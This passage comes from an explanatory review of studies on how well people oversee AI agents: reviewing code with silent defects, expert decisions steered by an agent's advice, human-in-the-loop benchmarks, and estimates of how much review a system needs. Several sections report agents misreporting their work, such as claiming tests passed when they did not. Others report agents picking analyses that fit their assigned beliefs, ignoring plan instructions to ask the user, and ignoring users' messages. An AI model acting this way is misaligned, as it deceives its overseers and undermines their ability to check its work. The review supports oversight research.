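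A participant who ran the first two billing tests and handed in the code with confidence would do well on perceived and behavioural oversight, even though the code would still fail to refund the members.

### What participants found and how sure they were

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and noticed four more that they failed to repair. That is near the lower end of the detection rates in ordinary code review, although here people could run the code. The results varied greatly by task:

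| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.1 | 8.7 minutes |
| Record attendance | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 | 7.3 minutes |
| Report machine status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 | 7.9 minutes |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 4.3 | 6.4 minutes |
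| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 | 10.1 minutes |
| Add up bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 | 6.1 minutes |

Confidence was high whether or not people had found the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 cases where they missed the defect or failed to repair it. After they learned their first-round results, their average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09, which could easily be chance.

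Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when participants resolved the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the 16 participants who resolved only one of the two silent defects, ten said they had been more thorough on that one. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough.

The time participants spent is similarly hard to interpret. They took an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, but the longer figure includes repairing the code and testing it again. The billing task had the highest success rate and the shortest average time, so slower reviews are not necessarily better. Participants who resolved a defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, against 43% for the others), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A tool that measured attention by activity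 could therefore misclassify careful reviewers as idle. Neither eye-tracking nor smartwatch data reliably predicted who would succeed.

More skilled programmers resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though participants rated their own skill and only six were beginners and seven advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, so they had little sense that they needed more help.

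The paper gives no false alarm rate, so we don't know how often participants broke correct code while trying to improve it. The agent's first version was wrong in four of the six tasks. Reviewers of a more reliable agent would see defects less often, and research on vigilance suggests they would miss a larger share of them.

### Where the reviews broke down

The researchers followed each of the 71 reviews to find out where it stopped:

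| What happened | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but the test could not reveal the defect | 5 |
| A test revealed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect after a revealing test | 26 |
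| The participant resolved the defect by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 reviews, participants went beyond the required checks, but their extra checks were usually too generic. They might run the supplied example again, or ask the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. One participant copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. By contrast, another noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, wrote a test for that and saw it fail.

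In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful reviews, participants never produced evidence of the defect. Once participants had that evidence, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases and repaired it in 26. They therefore had much more trouble choosing a test than interpreting the result.

In the second round, participants resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks revealed the defect in 57% of reviews, up from 42%, and they misread the evidence less often. The increases in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant, but the increase in checks that revealed the defect was not. Part of the improvement may come from participants learning that the tasks contained traps, which one participant reported suspecting. At work, developers may never find out which defects they missed.

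### Small checks and concrete examples

Even a very small piece of code can be hard to judge. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge ten AI-written assertions each. Assertions are short statements that test whether a function's result is right, and each was shown with a different short function and its description. The programmers recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, with confidence around 4 out of 5 in both cases. For one incorrect assertion, 90% of the people who saw it thought it was correct.

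People took longer when they correctly rejected a bad assertion (123 seconds) than when they accepted it (97 seconds). They had nothing to repair here, which suggests that repairs didn't account for all the extra time in the silent-defect experiment. Programming experience didn't predict accuracy, although it did in that experiment. Plain-English explanations of the assertions didn't help overall, and explanations that left out a condition made people more confident than no explanation did.

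Concrete examples look more promising. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) had 15 programmers try to pick out a correct reference function from four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. When an assistant first showed them two tests and asked whether the code should pass each one, their average success rate was 84%, compared with 40% without the tests. When they had to write the expected output themselves, the rate was 64%, which was not significantly better than 40%.

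One test asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4 and 6, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to write their own answer wrote 3. Recognising a correct result seems easier than producing one, though people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

The tests narrowed each participant's choices, because the assistant removed the functions that contradicted their answers. The researchers had also selected tests that would expose one or two of the faulty functions. The study shows how much a good diagnostic check can help, but an agent that doesn't know about its own defect may not come up with one.

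### Just after a visible failure

Overall, Dissanayake and colleagues did not find that an obvious mistake made people more careful with the agent's next piece of work. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

But the order of the tasks seemed to matter. When the silent defect came immediately after the visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9%). The researchers suggest that the failure briefly made people more alert and that one success undid this.

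The 11 cases come from only six people, and one more success among them would have made the difference statistically insignificant in a simple comparison of the cases. The paper's totals also imply that the other group resolved 13 defects rather than 12, which changes little. A more basic problem is that fading alertness should return people to their starting rate of about 39%, and 9% is far below that. Either a correct task after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, or these six people were unusually weak or unlucky. The researchers call the result suggestive.

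### How developers oversee agents at work

Participants in an experiment have no say in how the agent works, while developers can configure it and decide what to give it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. They found four forms of oversight work:

- A priori control means setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
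- Co-planning means working out the approach with the agent, dividing the task and sometimes writing a crucial piece of code for it to follow.
- Real-time monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- Post hoc review means checking and correcting the finished result.

Developers talked most about reviewing an agent's results after it finished, and they rarely monitored its actions in real time. They usually gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less, so there was little to watch. They kept the tasks small partly so that they could test each one separately and limit changes to a few files.

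The developers found the agent's code hard to review because they hadn't written it. They also felt they had to review all of it again whenever the agent corrected something, since it might have changed other parts. One still read and approved every line, but several treated passed tests as proof that the code was right. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured every requirement, nobody would need to look at the code.

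That argument is reasonable, but its condition is hard to meet. The billing code had passed its tests too. If the agent also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, for instance by expecting a total of £50 after a full refund. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software features in stages, code that passed the agent's own final test passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, the average pass rate was 52.9% after a passed self-test and 47.9% after a failed one, so the agents' own tests were very weak predictors of the hidden-test results.

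Sometimes the agent's report of its tests is wrong as well. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported what it had done, for example by claiming that tests had passed when they hadn't. That share grew over time, even as episodes became less frequent overall. The analysis includes only problems that developers noticed and mentioned, so it can't show how many defects they missed.

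Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed the 17 developers in July and August 2025, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The study identifies habits among experienced users but doesn't measure how common they are. Agents now take on much longer tasks, which would leave developers with more to monitor and more code to review at the end.

### What subgoals would and would not change

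Each task in the silent-defect experiment was a single small function, and participants could see all its requirements at once. Dividing the code further would probably not have exposed many of the defects.

A subgoal could help if it stated a testable result. For example, "A £50 charge and a £50 refund leave a total of £0" is a diagnostic check, whereas "Process the refunds" gives a reviewer little idea of what to check. Testable subgoals would be most useful in the 34 reviews that never produced evidence of the defect. If all of those participants had seen a revealing test and then resolved the defect as often as the others who saw one (26 of 35), about 25 more would have resolved it, raising the total from 28 to about 53 of 71 (75%). This estimate is optimistic because people who came up with a revealing test themselves were probably better at using the result.

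The subgoals still have to be right. An agent that has misread the billing rules might write a wrong subgoal, such as "refunded and cancelled charges do not affect the total", and its code would meet it. A person who knows the rules could supply the expected totals instead, but in the missing-number test, a much simpler case, half of the people who had to supply the expected result got it wrong. It may be safer for the agent to propose an example and the person to check it against the original request.

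Subgoals would be less help to the five participants who misread a revealing result, unless the display showed the expected total beside the actual one. They would not help the four who recognised the defect but couldn't repair it. If a single success does make people less careful, approving a long series of subgoals could also make a reviewer more likely to miss the one that is wrong.

Dividing the work can hide a defect that arises when the pieces are combined. In the tag task, the code merged "HIIT" and "hiit" correctly and then separated them again in the final sorting step. A reviewer who tested the merging as its own subgoal would have seen it work and could reasonably have concluded that the code handled capital letters correctly. To catch the defect, she would have to repeat the test on the finished function.

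*FeatureArc* found a related problem when agents built code in stages. In 94.9% of cases, agents that failed a stage never noticed the error. When their own tests still passed at a later stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. A reviewer who checks only the newest stage would miss many of these errors because they are in earlier stages.

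## Experts who settle each decision with an agent

The billing program had one correct total, so the right test could show that the code was wrong. Other steps in a plan have several defensible options, and the reviewer has to judge which suits the purpose of the work. A detection rate is meaningless for such steps, but researchers can measure how often people choose an option only because the agent favoured it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured this among 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of an intervention.

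### Four choices and a recommendation

The participants acted as lead analysts for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the board's condition was a productivity rise of about 3% to 4%. Participants had data on the farms and about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8.

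Before they could make a recommendation, they had to settle four questions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels directly, with statistical adjustments |
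| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

The board had not defined productivity. Suppose farmers who use the service harvest 5% more per hectare but also spend 4% more per hectare on seed, labour and other running costs. The 5% rise in yield per hectare meets the board's condition, but yield per pound of operating cost rises by only about 1% (1.05 ÷ 1.04), which doesn't. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the cooperative is shorter of land or money.

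Without participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) on the German site KIberblick.

### How much the agent decided

Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. Without its influence, they would have done so about half of the time. Switching the agent's preference to a given option raised the share of people who chose that option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, its preference determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, people decided for themselves and agreed with the agent half of the time by coincidence.

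When the agent argued against a side the participant had already taken, 60% of participants switched, and Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of its disagreement at 53 percentage points. There were probably few such cases. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, so the participant could have spoken first in only about 46 of 200, and the coin flip would have set the agent against the participant in roughly half of those. Even so, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

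凤凰网 reports that more experience, better education and lower trust in AI did not reliably protect people. Nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less, and they all knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Someone who had spent years with the cooperative might have had firmer views on what to measure.

The agent's preference had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). That result is compatible with anything from no effect to about 35 points. The researchers also estimated that the agent could make people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own figures, but this estimate was even less certain (p = 0.11).

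The agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier decisions. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of the four choices could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points. That is as much as the board's whole threshold. The agent's four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. With 50 participants, the difference is ten people at most, and Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. But it suggests that a manager who reviews only the recommendation does so too late, because the choice between yield per hectare and yield per cost may already have decided it.

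### What participants said afterwards

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who didn't mention it weren't necessarily hiding its role. Someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason, which is just as valid if the agent thought of it first.

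For a manager, though, such explanations are poor evidence of independent judgement, and so is confidence. KIberblick reports that people who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent's preferences.

People behaved similarly before they had AI agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed these professionals as much as students. The students admitted this, but the professionals largely denied it and cited the property and the neighbourhood instead.

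### Whether following the agent is a mistake

Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* approved plans that were wrong, whereas these decisions had no wrong option. In 39% of these decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Someone who has no view on how to weight the farms loses little by accepting a reasonable suggestion, and saves time for the decisions she cares about.

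The agent may also have prevented real mistakes. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses made without AI (about 6 of 11 people) and 6% of those made with it (about 3 of 50). Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The analyses without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But the 11 people reportedly chose to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised, and they may have been less skilled or less careful to begin with.

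Even if the agent did prevent those flaws, participants' approval is weak evidence of which measure suits the cooperative. Most of those who followed an argument for yield per hectare would have followed one for yield per cost if the coin had landed the other way. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether people found the arguments convincing or simply went along, but the result for the cooperative is the same.

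Outside the experiment, nobody assigns the agent's preferences at random, so it follows its own. In a test without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so many analysts who use it could end up with the same choices. If two analysts used this agent separately and each followed it 86% of the time, they would agree on all four analytical decisions in about a third of cases, compared with 6% if each chose at random. A manager who saw them agree could easily take it as independent confirmation that their choices were right.

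An agent that isn't instructed to take a side might argue less persistently, and people might then follow it less often. The trial also covers only one task with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. Still, an effect much smaller than 72 points would matter.

### What experts gain and lose by dividing the task

Experts can resist an agent's choices by exploring the problem themselves and directing the agent piece by piece. Ma and colleagues saw that this takes time in their study of 20 professionals who built a model to predict which employees would leave a company. Participants had 30 minutes for a task taken from a hiring assessment that gave applicants several days.

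The data did not record who had left, so they also had to use their judgement to choose a substitute measure, such as a sharp fall in the number of meetings a person attends. When the agent worked alone, it built this measure from the same variables it then used to make predictions. If attending fewer meetings counts as leaving, a model that uses the number of meetings will predict leaving almost perfectly without capturing anything about who actually leaves. This is why the reported accuracies of the agent's models were about 90% or more.

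Fifteen participants trained a model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, although four were experts in data science. The two participants who noticed or avoided it were both data scientists.

Four of the eight experts explored the data and divided the task at the planning stage, compared with one of the 12 novices. Only those four experts gave the agent critical guidance when reviewing its work. In the table, completeness is how much of the required work people delivered, and validity is how well they handled the missing data and avoided errors such as the circular prediction.

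| How people planned | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task description into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

The gap in completeness is large, but the gap in validity is much less certain, because the researchers could score only the parts that people had reached, and those who divided the task had reached few. Two of the eight experts had a complete analysis running at the end, compared with half of the novices.

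Some experts understood the work better than novices did. On questions about what they had built, experts averaged 51% and novices 22%, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed everything to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result, so their expertise evidently didn't help.

Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they would supervise the agent. Seven of the 12 were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. Reading the agent's output closely didn't make up for missing knowledge. Two novices who did so still scored only 38% on validity.

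The time limit may make dividing the task look worse than it is. Someone who spends 20 minutes getting to know the data has little to show after 30, but could be well ahead after three days. Ma and colleagues studied one task and 20 people from one company, and they present their findings as hypotheses to test.

### Approving a plan decision by decision

Suppose an agent stops at each of the cooperative's four decisions, recommends an option, gives a reason and asks for approval. The user formally makes every choice. This is close to what happened in the trial, where the agent usually spoke first and seldom explained why a competent analyst might disagree. The researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option".

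They suggest that agents should give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but the trial tested neither. Asking first would give people a chance to form an opinion, but most of those who already had one gave it up when the agent disagreed. The agent may therefore need to present both sides even after the user has answered.

Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies that showed people the choices an agent had made without asking. One came from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, the other from the University of Washington. People deferred less to the agent and considered more alternatives, but needed more time or mental effort. Neither study compared this approach with asking the user questions at the start.

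Approving decisions separately can also hide how they combine. In the employee model, a reviewer could reasonably approve a fall in meetings as a sign that someone is leaving, then approve the number of meetings as a predictor on another screen, without noticing that together they make the prediction circular. When Ma's participants reviewed another analysis without AI, 70% objected that it had left out people who didn't use the product it was about. None objected that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlations were practically zero (about −0.005), which they could notice only by comparing the text with the numbers.

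An agent can also try several analyses and show the user only the one it selects. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing beliefs and the same data on questions in politics, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reported opposite conclusions, and after exploring the data they tended to select final analyses that matched their assigned beliefs. A reviewer who sees only the selected analysis can find every step reasonable.

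Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent could help by running all of them. The cooperative's four decisions give 16 combinations, few enough to fit on one screen. If 15 of them showed a benefit above the board's threshold, the analyst could accept the agent's choices without much discussion. If the result depended on whether productivity meant yield per hectare or yield per cost, she would know to ask the board which it meant.

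## Benchmarks that put a person in the loop

Most benchmarks measure how often an agent completes a task alone. An organisation that plans to have people supervise the agent needs to know how often they succeed together. A benchmark can include a person in several ways:

- A real user works with the agent on the benchmark's tasks. Researchers can then measure joint success, time and attention, but they need new sessions with people for every new model.
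- A simulated user, which is a language model with instructions to act like a person, comments on the agent's work and answers its questions. This measures how well the agent uses help.
- An annotator reads the records of finished runs and marks where they went wrong. The marks serve as an answer key for testing how well models find errors.

A benchmark with a simulated user can't measure how closely a person would pay attention. The simulated user has no other work to do, doesn't get bored after 50 approvals, and often has information about the right answer that a real reviewer would lack. Language models do overlook things in long records, but not for the same reasons as a tired person. A developer could program a simulated user to ignore half of the errors, but the result would then depend on the developer's guess about how many errors people miss.

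### Help from a simulated user

Microsoft's researchers tested *Magentic-UI* on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing the web, reading files and running code. The agent used GPT-4o. A simulated user commented on the plan before the agent started, responded when the agent asked for help, and gave an answer if the agent produced none.

| Help | Correct answers | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
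|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with the same model and a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The last column understates the help because it leaves out the comments on plans. In the version with human-written plans, the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks (about 29), while the total improvement over the agent alone was about 35 tasks. The paper doesn't report how many of those 29 answers were right, so they could explain most of the gain or much less. The human-written plans also often contained the correct answer. The researchers instructed the simulated user not to reveal it, but the simulated user still did so in 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself.

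Once the agent had started, the simulated user spoke only when asked, so it could not point out an error that the agent hadn't suspected. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real user can step in at any time. That seems right only for a user who knows as much as the simulated one, and few people who ask an agent a question already have a correct plan for answering it.

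### Real users

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) paired agents with both simulated and real users to plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper, or analyse tables of data. The user and the agent shared a workspace, and either could act at any time.

The simulated users had information that the agent lacked, such as a budget limit for the trip. With their help, the best version of the agent usually produced better work but finished fewer tasks within the 30-step limit. In travel planning, GPT-4o finished 87% of its plans alone and 74% with the simulated user, while the average quality of the finished plans rose from 0.59 to 0.67 out of 1. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average falls slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average, calculated the same way, rises from 0.57 to 0.64. When the agent failed, it was often because it ignored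 the user's messages.

Shao and colleagues then had 99 real people work with the GPT-4o agent in 150 runs, all of which produced a result. People preferred the joint result to the agent's solo work for 86% of the travel plans, 74% of the data analyses and 66% of the related-work sections. But the solo agent worked only from the person's first request, and people may have favoured work they had helped to make.

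*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to step-by-step review. The agent shows each proposed action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects, so a user who looks away approves the action by default. She can also pause the agent, do a few steps herself and hand back control. Three of the authors acted as users on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites.

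| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, agent alone | 48% | 4% |
| Success, person and agent | 95% | 81% |
| Success, person alone | 89% | 89% |
| Person's steps, out of all steps in joint work | 1.1 of 7.5 | 4.2 of 8.9 |

With GPT-4o, people intervened 0.73 times per task and took 15% of the steps. They needed 9.9 steps when working alone, so the agent saved them a lot of clicking. The step count excludes the effort of watching every step the agent took, and the paper reports no times. The joint success rate was higher than people's own with GPT-4o and lower with the much weaker Llama model, but each gap was only about two tasks.

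CowPilot also uses the agent's judgment of whether it succeeded, unless the user overrules it, so a task with an error that both missed would count as a success.

### Errors caught or information supplied

CowPilot's users often stepped in when the agent was stuck, for instance because it kept repeating an invalid action. They also corrected obvious mistakes, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order. These corrections required little information that the agent didn't have, and the errors were among the easiest to notice.

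In the other two benchmarks, more of the gain probably came from information the user supplied. The travel score in Collaborative Gym depended partly on constraints that only the simulated user knew, so an agent working alone lost points for missing requirements it had never seen. Real users who analysed data mainly contributed new questions. A better test of review would give the agent all of the user's information at the start, so any remaining gain would have to come from the person's corrections or skill.

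None of these benchmarks reports how many errors people missed or how many sound steps they rejected. The experiments with planted dangerous commands and silent defects come closer to a benchmark of human detection. Researchers could build such a benchmark from a fixed set of runs, some sound and some with known errors, and use it to compare displays and groups of reviewers.

### Whether the agent does what the plan says

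Feedback on a plan helps only if the agent follows the plan. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first, such as a hotel's ratings or its prices. The 160 tasks came from customer service and from everyday applications such as email and banking.

On the retail tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the first item in 91% of runs when the plan put it first, and in fewer than 1% when the plan put the other item first. With no plan, it looked up the first item in 85% of runs, so deleting a plan that put that item first would have changed little and could have given the false impression that the agent was ignoring the plan. Across two models and three groups of tasks, switching the plan's priority changed how often the agent made a given choice by 67 to 99 percentage points.

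Without a plan, the agent's choice of which item to handle first depended heavily on list order. When Li and colleagues reversed the list of a customer's orders or bookings, the share of runs in which the agent started with the item that had originally been first fell by 63 to 98 percentage points. With a stated priority, list order made almost no difference. A reviewer may therefore achieve more by settling a choice the plan leaves open than by rewording steps the agent would have taken anyway.

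The plan's text was much less useful for predicting whether the whole task would succeed. In 1,080 complete runs, having a plan changed the success rate by between −19 and +8 points, and in the customer-service tasks all the differences could be due to chance. The study also tested only the order of two harmless lookups. An instruction to stop and ask the user may be harder to follow. The older agent that planned the trip to Japan had such an instruction in its plan but usually chose the itinerary without asking.

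### Finding the step that went wrong

Studies in which annotators read finished runs give some evidence of how much work a careful review takes. For the Who&When dataset, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In each run, the experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

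The experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run, although more than two thirds of the runs had ten steps or fewer. They knew that every run had failed. Even so, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so the final labels don't show how often people working separately would have picked the same step.

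Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps. The model read the record all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. These are the results for the shorter runs:

| How the model read the record | Correct agent, answer unknown | Exact step, answer unknown | Exact step, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
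| By halves | 30.1% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

Reading step by step helped the model find the exact step, but only when it was given the correct answer to the original question. Without the answer, which a reviewer rarely has, no method beat a random guess. Reading everything at once was much better for identifying the responsible agent. In the step-by-step method, the model stopped at the first step it flagged, so a single false alarm ended the search before the real mistake. In a separate set of longer runs, all three methods found the exact step close to 0% of the time once the record had more than about 90 steps.

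*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), another dataset of this kind, contains 148 long traces with human labels. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Both sets of results come from models that are now old. Recent models did better on the related task of finding the decision that a programmer should have checked, but none scored above 0.61 out of 1.

Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be due to problems with the labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues often placed the origin of a failure earlier than the experts had. They also searched the text of the Who&When records for crashes. In 26 of the 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The experts blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25 such runs that the paper compares. Some of these runs might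 have failed anyway because of earlier mistakes. But someone looking for an agent's wrong step can easily miss a fault in the surrounding software.

### How much review a system needs

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate how many of an agent's results people would have to review to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent chose one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. Verdicts below a certain confidence would go to a clinician, and the rest would pass without review. The resulting reliability is:

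share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would reach the right verdict 90% of the time, without having clinicians review the cases. Using half of the cases, they looked for the confidence threshold that required the least review while giving a reliability of at least 81%, five points above their target of 76%. They then applied that threshold to the other half. A system qualified if the lower end of the estimated range for its reliability was at least 76%.

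| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of cases | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Share of verdicts for review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy of accepted verdicts | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |

For Sonnet 5, the calculation is 0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%. The two systems were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5's confidence better indicated which verdicts were wrong. If reviewers checked verdicts at random, they would have to check nearly half of each system's cases to reach 81%. Choosing cases by confidence reduced the share of cases to check by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and 9 for GPT-5.4.

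Both systems could have reached the 76% target with less review, since they ended up well above it. They overshot partly because of the safety margin and partly because agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, which leaves few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values and would have needed review of every case. The gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also depends on what counts as success. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a correct verdict as a failure if the agent had reached it by a seriously flawed process, the two systems needed review of 41.6% and 46.9% of cases, respectively.

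The assumed accuracy of reviewers matters even more. If they were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, people would need to review 41.6% of Sonnet 5's verdicts, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's, and every verdict from nine of the 16 systems. Reviewers would also never see the mistakes an agent made with high confidence. About 43 of the 264 verdicts that Sonnet 5 could pass without review were wrong.

To reach a success rate of 90%, reviewers would also have to catch a much higher share of errors than people did in most of the experiments with code, plans and web tasks. If Sonnet 5 was equally accurate in both halves of the cases, about 60 of the 111 verdicts it sent for review were wrong. Reviewers would have to correct about 49 of those 60 (81%) without changing any of the other 51. For GPT-5.4, they would have to correct about 37 of 52 (72%) and leave 95 correct verdicts alone.

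Suppose the reviewers instead performed like the programmers who judged AI-written assertions, who caught about half of the wrong ones and rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. If the reviewers also found the right verdict whenever they rejected a wrong one, reliability would be about 77% with Sonnet 5 and about 73% with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, reviewing 39% of the cases would achieve almost nothing, because the false alarms would cancel out nearly all of the corrections.

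Clinicians may do much better than this on cases in their own field. Chatrath and colleagues also report that, with the same threshold, Sonnet 5 would still qualify with a reviewer success rate as low as 67.7%, and GPT-5.4 with one as low as 80.5%. A hospital could test whether its reviewers reach these rates by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work.
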